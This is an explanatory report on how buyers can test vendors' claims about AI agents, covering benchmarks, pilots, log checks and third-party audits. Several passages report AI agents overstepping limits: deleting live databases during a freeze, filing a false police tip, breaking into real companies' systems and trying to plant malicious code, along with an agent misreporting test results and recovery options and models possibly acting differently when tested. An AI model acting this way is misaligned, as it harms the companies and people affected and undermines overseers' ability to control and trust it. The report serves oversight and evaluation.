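Claims of autonomy are harder to test because vendors rarely quantify them. In March 2024 the startup Cognition introduced Devin as a fully autonomous software engineer. It published one figure, a 13.86% success rate at resolving issues from the programming benchmark SWE-bench. Answer.AI, a company that builds its own AI tools, used Devin for a month and reported the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Of the 20 tasks it counted, three succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive.

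Devin's success rate of three in 20, or 15%, is almost exactly Cognition's own figure, although the tasks were different and the sample was so small that the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The test is therefore no evidence against the benchmark score, but it is evidence against the description "fully autonomous", particularly because the team couldn't predict which tasks would work. Some tasks failed even though they resembled earlier successes, so nobody could give Devin only the tasks it could do.

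In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), an engineer at Liquid AI describes keeping the subscription after learning to expect 30% to 50% of the work from Devin and to split big functions into smaller ones that Devin could test. Cognition's 2025 performance review of Devin reports that the share of Devin's proposed code changes that customers merged had doubled. Better models probably explain much of this, but customers may also have become better at choosing tasks. The merge rate isn't comparable with Answer.AI's count because it leaves out tasks that Devin abandons before proposing a change. Coding models have also improved so much since January 2025 that Answer.AI's count is very weak evidence about the Devin on sale now.

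A larger test of autonomy has tracked that improvement. The Remote Labor Index gives agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. Human graders compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent's rate was 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% that November.

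Anthropic itself published the 41.3% when it launched Fable 5.2, along with scores of about 21% each for its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Center's write-up covers earlier results, only up to Fable 5. It names the Center's partner, Scale Labs, as running the manual evaluations, and gives an address where developers can request an evaluation of their model. I infer from this that Scale is the likeliest grader of Fable 5.2 too. Before calling the 41.3% an independent result, a buyer should ask Anthropic or Scale who ran the agent and who graded its work.

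The choice of grader can change the result a lot. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until its overall pass rate on older models matched the human graders' 3.3%. On newer models, it passed far too many projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model in design software to notice this. If such a judge had inflated the 41.3% by the same factor of about 2.5, the human figure would be under 17%, little better than Fable 5's.

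The test conditions also changed for the July results. The Center moved each model to the strongest commercial scaffold for its family, gave it up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The spending limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The Center says the critic improved results, but not by how much. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better test conditions, and a customer who runs Fable 5 without a critic should expect worse results.

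Testers can even lose access to a model during a test. US export controls interrupted the evaluation of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The success rate was then 16.1%, and would have been 14.6% if all the missing projects had failed. The Center later reported 15.8%, which equals 38 successes out of 240, so it presumably finished the remaining projects.

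### Epoch AI's own work

Much office work, unlike freelance projects, has no finished human version to compare with. Epoch AI had its staff grade models on tasks from their own jobs, by the standard they would apply to a colleague. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

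In November, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On Epoch's own work they were 17 points apart, with Fable 5.2 at about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%. The index alone would have given a buyer no reason to expect this gap.

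None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. The models earned credit for parts of a task, so an average of 82% isn't the share of work that was ready to use, and a person still had to fix the rest. Hong found that they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own output to better human work. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, which suggests that some narrower jobs are closer to automation.

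The sample is small for comparing models. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the average gap would be about 17 points, as large as the gap itself. The finding that no model met the standard on any task is more reliable, at least for Epoch's kind of work. For another employer, the method is more useful than the ranking. A retailer could have its best support staff grade an agent on 50 of last month's difficult tickets, using the rules they use to review new colleagues.

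### Testing the version on sale

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on real voters' questions. McQue (2026) reported the October results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were wrong or outdated. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, adds that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. Anthropic's Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

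Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the testers had sent some questions through its API, the interface developers use to build their own products. The testers replied that they had compared the API with the website internally and found similar results.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. Anthropic gives Claude default instructions on its website, which a developer using the API has to replace, so some of the test answers came from a different deployment than the one voters use on the website. But Anthropic also sells access to the API. For a county that builds a voter helpline on it, the API results are the relevant ones, and the objection implies that the county may have to add safeguards itself.

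The testers could settle the dispute by publishing their comparison. If the true error rates were 33% through the API and 10% on the website, 50 questions on each would usually be enough to show the difference. Detecting a five-point difference would take more than 1,000 questions on each.

A mismatch can also favour the product under test. Magesh and colleagues compared the legal tools with GPT-4, which they ran through OpenAI's API without a legal database and told not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. That instruction made GPT-4 commit to an answer more often and probably raised its error rate. The legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but part of their advantage may come from the prompt.

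NPR also ran its own test with five chatbots and three invented New York voters. All five chatbots at first declined to say whom to vote for. After two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was "in a hurry", all but Google's Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September.

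Both replies are about how often the problem occurs, which NPR hadn't measured. They would be good defenses of a claimed error rate, but not of a rule that a chatbot never recommends candidates, because a single recommendation breaks that rule, however hard the tester had to push. A retailer should test an agent's refund limit the same way, by having someone try to persuade the agent to exceed it.

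### How long a result lasts

Outsiders usually start testing after the product is on sale, and the product often changes before they publish, so sellers can dismiss almost any outside result as out of date. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI after Magesh and colleagues had finished testing the first. Anthropic changed Claude's default instructions on voting advice around the time of NPR's story, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

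Sellers sometimes correctly say that a new version fixes the problem, as with Devin. But this is a new claim, which the seller can support by running the old questions again. The rerun is fairer if the tester has kept some questions unpublished, since the seller may have fixed only the answers it knew about. The buyer can also ask for notice before the seller changes the model or its instructions, to allow time to rerun a private set of questions.

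### Who does the testing

A tester may be independent of the seller and still have an interest in the result. Epoch's graders know their own jobs better than anyone, but they have a reason to hope a machine can't do them. Answer.AI builds AI tools for programmers. Cognition, which sells Devin, also runs the FrontierCode benchmark. Scale AI, which runs Scale Labs, sells data to AI developers. Meta, which competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. Dewey Square Group, the consulting firm that ran the election test, has its origins in Democratic politics.

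A tester's interest in the outcome doesn't show that a result is wrong. It matters most where grading depends on taste, as in graphic design, and least where anyone can look up the answer. For example, Dewey Square found that Claude gave dates that were too late for Michigan's registration deadline, which anyone can check regardless of Dewey Square's politics. Registering the questions in advance, as Magesh and colleagues did, limits how much an interested tester can skew the results.

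### Contracts that forbid publication

Some software licences forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without the maker's consent. These terms are called DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle responded by adding a ban to its licence. In 2003 a New York court stopped the maker of McAfee antivirus software from using such a clause, partly because its wording misled customers about their rights.

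The large model developers have generally not relied on such bans. The 2025 standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic restricted customers from using the service to build competing models but had no general ban on publishing test results. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, it told Wired that OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard practice in the industry. Amazon's cloud terms, which also cover AI services, have long allowed customers to publish benchmarks if they disclose enough for others to repeat the tests. In return, Amazon may test the customer's products and publish the results.

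Companies that build finished agents on these models write their own contracts, which can be stricter. Magesh and colleagues found the conditions of use for legal AI far more restrictive than those in other fields. Even without a restrictive clause, a seller can refuse access, as Thomson Reuters did at first. A buyer should search a draft contract for words such as "benchmark", "competitive" and "performance", and read the confidentiality terms, which may cover test results without mentioning them. If the seller won't allow publication, the buyer can ask for the right to hire an outside tester and to share the results with regulators and other customers.

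## Pilots, production records and customer testimony

Outside testers choose their own tasks, so even a careful independent test may not apply to a buyer's work. A pilot on the buyer's own cases can show how reliably the agent handles that work, provided the buyer decides beforehand what result would count as failure.

A hypothetical wholesaler receives 5,000 supplier invoices a month and is considering an agent that matches each invoice to a purchase order, enters it in the accounts and schedules the payment. The seller claims the agent is 99% accurate.

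### Setting limits and drawing cases

The wholesaler defines an error as a wrong supplier, amount, tax code or due date, or a missed duplicate invoice. An error is severe if it would send money to the wrong account or overpay a supplier by more than $1,000. The wholesaler will let the agent draft entries for a clerk to approve if the overall error rate is below 3%, and pay suppliers unattended if the rate of severe errors is below 0.1%, or five a month.

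Next it draws 600 invoices at random from everything that arrived in the past three months, including bad scans and disputed bills. Older invoices are useful because mistakes have had time to surface. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilots. One insurance team learned of errors only through later financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

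Testing on older invoices is also risky because the accounting system already contains the answers. The agent should work from a copy of the system as it stood before each invoice arrived. The seller shouldn't see the 600 invoices either, because an agent adjusted on them will score better on them than on next month's. Adjusting an agent for each client is otherwise a reasonable way to build a product, and one of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed does this by hand.

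### Keeping test actions from taking effect

The agent then processes the 600 invoices in shadow mode. It makes its usual tool calls, but the software sends every entry and payment to a holding file instead of carrying it out. Software has to enforce this separation because agents sometimes ignore instructions or find actions the instructions didn't cover.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's coding agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which protects the data even if the agent ignores a freeze. Backups need the same protection. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* describes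 a later case in which a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used one command to delete the live database of PocketOS, a software company, and the backups stored alongside it in nine seconds.

Anthropic had a failure of the second kind in its own testing. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups recent incidents into four categories, including the submission of a sensitive form on a real website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the details. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a police page about an unsolved homicide. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.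 Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

Anthropic says the incidents in its report had minimal real-world impact. In this case that was largely luck, because a spam filter kept the tip from reaching investigators. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The wholesaler can avoid the same gap by letting the agent make only the calls on an approved list, because any list of forbidden actions will leave something out.

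Shadow mode works better for testing agents that process invoices than agents that talk to customers. Once a support agent gives a different answer from the one staff gave, nobody knows what the customer would have said next. A proper test therefore lets the support agent talk to a small, randomly chosen share of real customers while staff watch.

### Grading blind and repeating some cases

Two experienced clerks grade the results. For each invoice, they see the agent's entry and the one staff made at the time, in the same format and in random order, without being told which is which. Hiding the source keeps the clerks from being harsher or kinder to the agent, and grading both entries also measures the staff's error rate. If staff made nine errors on the same invoices and the agent made six, the difference could easily be chance, but the wholesaler would at least know that the agent isn't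 far worse. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only 39% of respondents with deployed agents compared them with existing software or human work.

Graders also miss errors. If the wholesaler slips in 20 entries with known mistakes and the clerks catch 16, they are probably missing about a fifth of the agent's errors too. If they find six errors, then, the agent probably made seven or eight.

The agent then processes 50 randomly chosen invoices and every invoice it got wrong four more times each. The wholesaler leaves these reruns out of the error rate and uses them to separate erratic failures from repeatable ones. Repeatable failures often have an identifiable cause, such as a supplier that puts its tax on a second page.

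### What six errors in 600 allow

Suppose the clerks find six errors, one of them severe because the agent would have paid a supplier's old bank account.

| Question | Result | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the agent 99% accurate? | 6 errors in 600 (1%) | 0.4% to 2.2% | Undecided |
| May it draft entries for a clerk to approve? (limit 3%) | 6 errors in 600 (1%) | 0.4% to 2.2% | Yes |
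| May it pay suppliers unattended? (limit 0.1% severe) | 1 severe error in 600 (0.17%) | 0.004% to 0.93% | Not yet |

The 600 invoices are enough to answer the second question but far too few to answer the third. At 5,000 invoices a month, the interval for severe errors runs from about one every five months to 46 a month. The wholesaler could have foreseen this, because even with no severe errors, 600 invoices would only have shown that the rate was probably below 0.5%, five times the limit. Buyers should do this calculation before the pilot, while they can still change the sample size or the question.

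Showing that severe errors occur in fewer than 0.1% of invoices would take a fresh sample of 3,000 invoices with no severe errors, or 4,750 with one. At five minutes each, grading 3,000 invoices takes 250 hours. Making the worst errors harder to commit is probably less work. If the bank only pays accounts on a list that staff maintain, the agent can't send money to any other account, however often it makes mistakes.

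If five of the six errors came from one supplier's new template, the interval for the overall rate would be too narrow, and the next month's result would depend heavily on how many invoices that supplier sent.

### Widening permissions in stages

The wholesaler now lets the agent draft entries for live invoices, but a clerk must approve each one. The clerks' corrections are further evidence, as long as the clerks also catch the wrong drafts that the wholesaler plants.

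If a month of drafting goes well, the agent may pay invoices up to $500 to suppliers on the bank's list, with each payment held until the next morning so staff can cancel it. Later stages raise that limit, and each stage needs its own count of errors. Even if clerks approved thousands of drafts, that record can't show how often they would have missed a mistake if the payments had gone out overnight.

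Cautious deployment was common in 2025. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents in their survey ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams they interviewed often released an agent to their own employees first, because errors would do less harm and experts were close by. One agent that investigates software outages could only read the live systems and write reports for engineers.

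### Comparing the agent's log with another record

A good log can show what the agent did, when, for what amounts and with whose approval, but not whether entries are missing. The wholesaler can check for missing entries by comparing the log with its bank statement, which the agent doesn't write.

Zhao and colleagues recommend checking in both directions. Suppose the agent's log for its first live month contains 1,000 payments, and the bank shows 1,003 from the account the agent uses. The totals look close, but matching the payments one by one finds:

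- 996 payments that agree
- 2 payments with different amounts in the two records
- 2 payments in the agent's log that the bank never made
- 5 payments by the bank that are missing from the agent's log

The two phantom payments leave suppliers unpaid. The five unlogged ones are more worrying, but they may not be the agent's, because a clerk could have used the same account. The wholesaler can prevent that ambiguity by giving the agent its own login and giving each payment an ID that appears in both records. The log should also include the payee and the amount, because an entry such as "payment approved" doesn't show what a person approved.

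This check covers every payment, so it can find rare events that a sample of 600 would miss. It won't reveal a payment that matches in both records but that the wholesaler shouldn't have made, such as one for goods that never arrived. To find such payments, someone has to compare the payments with the warehouse's delivery records.

An agent's own account is much weaker evidence than either record. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he later recovered the data himself. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results. In another case, three of Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. *Safe, as They See It*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), reports that Anthropic at first concluded that Claude had believed the targets were simulated, but later decided that it had relied too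 much on what Claude said it believed.

Someone also has to search all of the logs. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the police tip sat in Anthropic's test logs for 72 days, until 28 September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for break-ins, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that had also had internet access. Anthropic found that set, which contained a fourth break-in, by chance in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

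Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of a search, especially when its designers already knew about them. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. A buyer who relies on an automated log search can plant a few dozen fake violations and count how many the search finds.

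### Retesting after changes

A pilot tests one deployment, and sellers often change the product after the sale. Newer models aren't always better for a given customer. Pan and colleagues describe a team that kept running an old model alongside its replacement because the new one broke parts of its agent. Customers who watch only for a new model name can miss other changes that do as much damage. The blog clawdbytes (2026) recounts how Anthropic's coding product got worse in the spring of 2026 because of a reduced effort setting, a fault that lost earlier parts of the conversation, and an instruction to write more briefly. Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April.

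The wholesaler could use rules like these.

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Model, effort setting, scaffold or the seller's instructions | Rerun the 600 pilot invoices in shadow mode before switching, and compare the versions invoice by invoice |
| A new tool or wider permissions | Test new cases that use the tool, then rerun the old ones |
| A new country, supplier format or company policy | Have clerks approve every affected invoice until a fresh sample passes |
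| Nothing that anyone knows of | Grade 200 random invoices a month, and investigate if there are six or more errors |
| A severe error, or any action outside the operating boundary | Go back one stage, find the cause and replay the case |

Comparing the two versions invoice by invoice shows more than comparing their average accuracy. Suppose the new version corrects four of the six old errors but gets 14 invoices wrong that the old version got right. Accuracy falls from 99% to 97.3%, and if the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. The 14 invoices may also have something in common that the seller can fix. An erratic agent's results will vary between runs even if the version hasn't changed, so the wholesaler should also rerun the old version if it still can.

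The monthly check is for gradual changes, such as more handwritten invoices or a rush at the end of the tax year. If the true error rate stays at 1%, a monthly sample of 200 will contain six or more errors about once in five years. If the rate rises to 4%, the check has about a four in five chance of catching it each month. The sample is far too small to track severe errors, so each one needs its own investigation.

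Giving an agent new permissions can matter more than giving it a new model. Brinsa argues that approval should cover the model, its permitted actions and its controls together, and should lapse when any of them changes or is found to differ from what people assumed. The break-ins support this, because Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it some.

Replaying a past failure is an easy way to retest an agent, but a pass is weak evidence that the problem is fixed. Brinsa describes an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. When Anthropic replayed the situation, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, and newer models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. Anthropic doubts that the newer models held back because they knew it was a test. The institute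 thinks this is unclear, because the newer models mention being tested far more often. A buyer has less reason to worry that an agent will recognize a test when the replay involves ordinary invoices, but should disguise a replay of a serious failure as normal work.

### What teams with live agents report

A buyer can also learn from other organisations' agents, and Pan and colleagues have some of the best data on them. They interviewed 20 teams and analysed 86 survey responses that described agents in production or in pilots, out of 306 received between July and October 2025. Reliability was the biggest difficulty in development. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test cases with known answers, and relied on user feedback, comparisons between live versions and monitoring. A seller that says its agent is "proven in production" may therefore never have measured the agent's error rate.

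Human checking was the most common way to evaluate an agent, used by 74% of survey respondents. But every question was optional and only 31 people answered this one, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. The researchers also recruited respondents largely through conferences, online courses and their own contacts.

The bigger limitation is that the study covers only agents that were put into use. Among respondents who had compared an agent with other software or human work, 83% preferred the agent. Teams that preferred the alternative would mostly have dropped the agent, so they would not be in the sample. The study is therefore very weak evidence of how often a company that buys an agent will succeed, though it is good evidence of how working agents are set up. Pan and colleagues present their figures as qualitative evidence about practice and are now following up with direct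 audits of deployed systems.

Collections of failures leave out successes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's own system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often than OpenAI's, because Anthropic may publish more incidents. Similarly, a seller with no incidents on the list may not publish any. The collections are still useful for choosing what to test. For example, an agent that invents facts to complete a form could also invent a missing invoice number.

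### Customer testimony

Sellers often quote customers who say that an agent has saved them time. Such customers may be sincere but mistaken, as programmers were in a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

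That trial used tools from early 2025, so its result doesn't show how much time today's agents save. One participant warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake. In a follow-up, METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks from August 2025. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

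METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. The gap in the first trial between what developers believed and what was measured is still the more useful finding for a buyer, because people's sense of time hasn't improved along with the models.

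The wholesaler can apply both lessons when the agent starts drafting live entries. Each day, the wholesaler lists the invoices, then randomly assigns half to clerks with the agent and half to clerks without it, and measures the total time, including corrections. Clerks shouldn't choose which invoices are handled with the agent, and unfinished invoices have to stay in the count. Otherwise, the agent could get all the easy invoices and look faster than it is.

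Another problem with published case studies is that the vendor chose them. Suppose a vendor has 200 customers whose resolution rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The five best will average about 83%. Even if case studies of those five are accurate, a new customer should expect a rate closer to 60%.

Most case studies compare the months before and after the purchase. Companies often buy an AI support agent when they are overwhelmed, and their response times might have improved anyway once the rush ended or new help pages were ready. Without a comparison group, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the agent. A case study also can't show how many of the vendor's other customers cancelled, or whether the version it describes is the one now on sale.

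A case study shows that the product has worked somewhere, and it may describe how much preparation that took. A buyer can learn more by asking for a list of every customer that started in a particular quarter and choosing whom to call. Customers who left are especially worth calling. The most useful questions are about facts the customer can look up, such as how many refunds staff reversed last month, what the agent isn't allowed to do, and what broke after the last update.

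## Third-party audits: access, independence and payment

A customer can describe how an agent worked in one company but can't see how the seller arrived at its accuracy figure. Outside testers usually can't either. After Magesh and colleagues found poor results for Westlaw's assistant, Thomson Reuters responded by citing about 90% accuracy in its own tests, which the researchers had no way to examine.

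An auditor could have done so. In an audit, an outside party examines a stated claim against set criteria, with access to evidence the public lacks. The auditor would have asked for every question, answer and grade behind the 90%, including any runs the company had left out. The company and the auditor would have agreed in advance what counted as an accurate answer, and a named person would have signed the conclusion. Requiring a signature seems to help, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites research on financial audits in which results improved when the lead auditor had to sign.

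An audit can confirm a misleading figure, for example if the vendor tested the agent mostly on easy questions. Outside testers choose their own questions, so they are more likely to expose this.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose audits for companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The auditor would use deep access to non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Four assurance levels indicate how much the auditor has to take on trust. The proposal's cost figures are loose estimates.

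| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the system, with safety filters on or off, and written statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months | Deeper access to the system, samples of test logs, records of decisions, and interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
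| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout, unannounced inspections, and several separate audit teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

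In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and were unsure when the top two levels would be.

At level 1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a dangerous ability, and a hurried buyer could easily read this as proof that the ability is absent. At level 2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations and checks that the tested model is the one on sale. This can expose cherry-picked results, which a level 1 audit would probably miss.

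An audit's findings can also be correct for what the auditor examined but not apply to the rest of the company. For example, a company might have a well-controlled flagship product and an internal tool with far broader permissions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

### What carries over to a purchased agent

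The proposal by Brundage and colleagues excludes companies that use other developers' models without significantly extending them, so it doesn't cover many sellers of agents. One of its four risk categories includes harm from systems that perform unreliably, but its levels are designed for questions such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack, not how often an agent refunds the wrong order.

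The level 2 methods also work well for audits. Suppose a seller graded 10,000 conversations, found 100 errors and advertises 99% accuracy. An auditor regrades 5% of the conversations, 500 drawn at random from the 9,900 that the seller marked correct, and finds errors in five of them. That suggests the seller missed about 99 errors, so the true error rate is about 2%. If the original 100 errors were real, the rate is between 1.3% and 3.3% even allowing for chance, which contradicts the seller's claim.

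The results file and grading instructions are more useful for checking this claim than the model's training data or hardware records, which an auditor doesn't need. With the file and instructions, a reader could recompute the score. Interviews also help, because an employee may remember a bad test run that the company deleted.

Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has yet produced generally accepted, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Reliability claims are easier to audit than safety claims in this respect, because a seller's accuracy claim can itself provide the criteria if it defines what counts as an error, the period covered and a decision rule.

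Some argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. That is reasonable for a claim that an agent will never do something dangerous, because the seller may not know how the model behaves in rare situations. It is too strict for a claim about last month's accuracy. If complete records show 11 errors in 2,000 conversations, that count is correct whether or not anyone has audited the model. A forecast for next month also depends on the model's developer, who could change the model.

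A buyer should also find out whose conversations the auditor sampled. If most came from hotels, the result is weak evidence of how the agent handles bank customers. If the seller withholds some records without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor count this against the seller, as financial auditors already do.

### Grading independence

Professional codes generally treat an auditor as either independent or not, based on personal and financial ties. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that this is too crude for auditing AI agents, partly because auditors now use AI themselves. The paper instead grades three aspects of independence, each from 0 to 3.

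| Grade | Who controls the auditor | AI components that auditor and audited share | Who could alter the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | A different model version, but the same tools, safeguards or hosting | The company that runs the agent or keeps its logs |
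| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | The log's provider, but only by inventing an entry before recording it |
| 3 | An outside firm that a third party appoints and pays | No trained component, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Only someone who has broken into the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. Suppose a company's internal audit team uses a second agent to check an invoice agent. Both agents run on the same model, and the team relies on the provider's ordinary logs. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the audit gets 0 overall. An outside firm that uses another vendor's model, a fixed program for matching invoices and secured records could get 2, 3 and 3, or 2 overall. A regulator's appointee would get 0 for running the audited company's model on evidence the agent had written about itself.

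Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest of an audit's three grades as its overall grade, because anyone who wants an undeserved good result needs only one weak point. This makes sense if the seller might cheat, but it leaves out the information in the other two grades. In their calculations, an internal team with different AI and secured records finds and reports at least 51.6% of faults of every type, compared with only 45.8% for an audit graded 2 in all three columns, yet the internal team's overall grade is 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, and they describe their suggested minimum grades for risky uses as provisional.

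Secure evidence can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a project that monitored 3,413 web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have saved only part of each page. In 74 of those cases, the saved copy ended exactly at the software's size limit. A valid digital signature wouldn't reveal the missing part. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to include whether it is complete, what population it came from and what was left out. A support agent's transcripts could have the same fault if the logging software cuts off long conversations, which are often the ones that go wrong.

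### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

The second column matters because similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose an agent checks its own work and misses a share a of its faults, and an auditing model misses a share b. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a fault is:

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

If two checks each miss 20% of faults, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That share is 4% with no correlation and 12% with a correlation of 0.5.

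Out of 1,000 faults, the agent misses 200. The auditor whose misses are uncorrelated with the agent's lets 40 of those through, and the one whose misses are correlated lets 120 through. Both auditors miss 20% of faults when tested alone, so a buyer can't use that rate to judge how useful either will be. A better test is to collect faults that the agent's own checks have missed and count how many the auditor finds.

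Adding more AI reviewers may not help much. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that provided about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults and their misses have that correlation. Any two reviewers will then both miss about 4.9% of faults. If the correlation arises because none of the models can detect certain faults, all nine together will still miss 4.6%. But if some faults are just harder to spot than others, the nine could miss as few as 0.9%. Tests on pairs of reviewers can't distinguish these cases, so a seller that advertises a panel of AI judges should test the whole panel.

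Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal audit like the one above finds and reports only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The calculation uses assumed values, and nobody has measured the figure on a real agent. They assume that 90% of the auditing model's misses have the same cause as the agent's, so that it catches 9.9% of what the agent missed. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what the auditing model catches, which gives 5.9% (0.6 × 9.9%). Other values they tried give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out any faults the human auditors would find themselves.

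### Who pays the auditor

Most sellers choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want to ban fees that depend on the findings, but they consider that insufficient because an auditor who hopes for more work still has a reason to please the client. They suggest limiting the share of an auditor's income that comes from one company and keeping audits separate from consulting. At level 3 and above, they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

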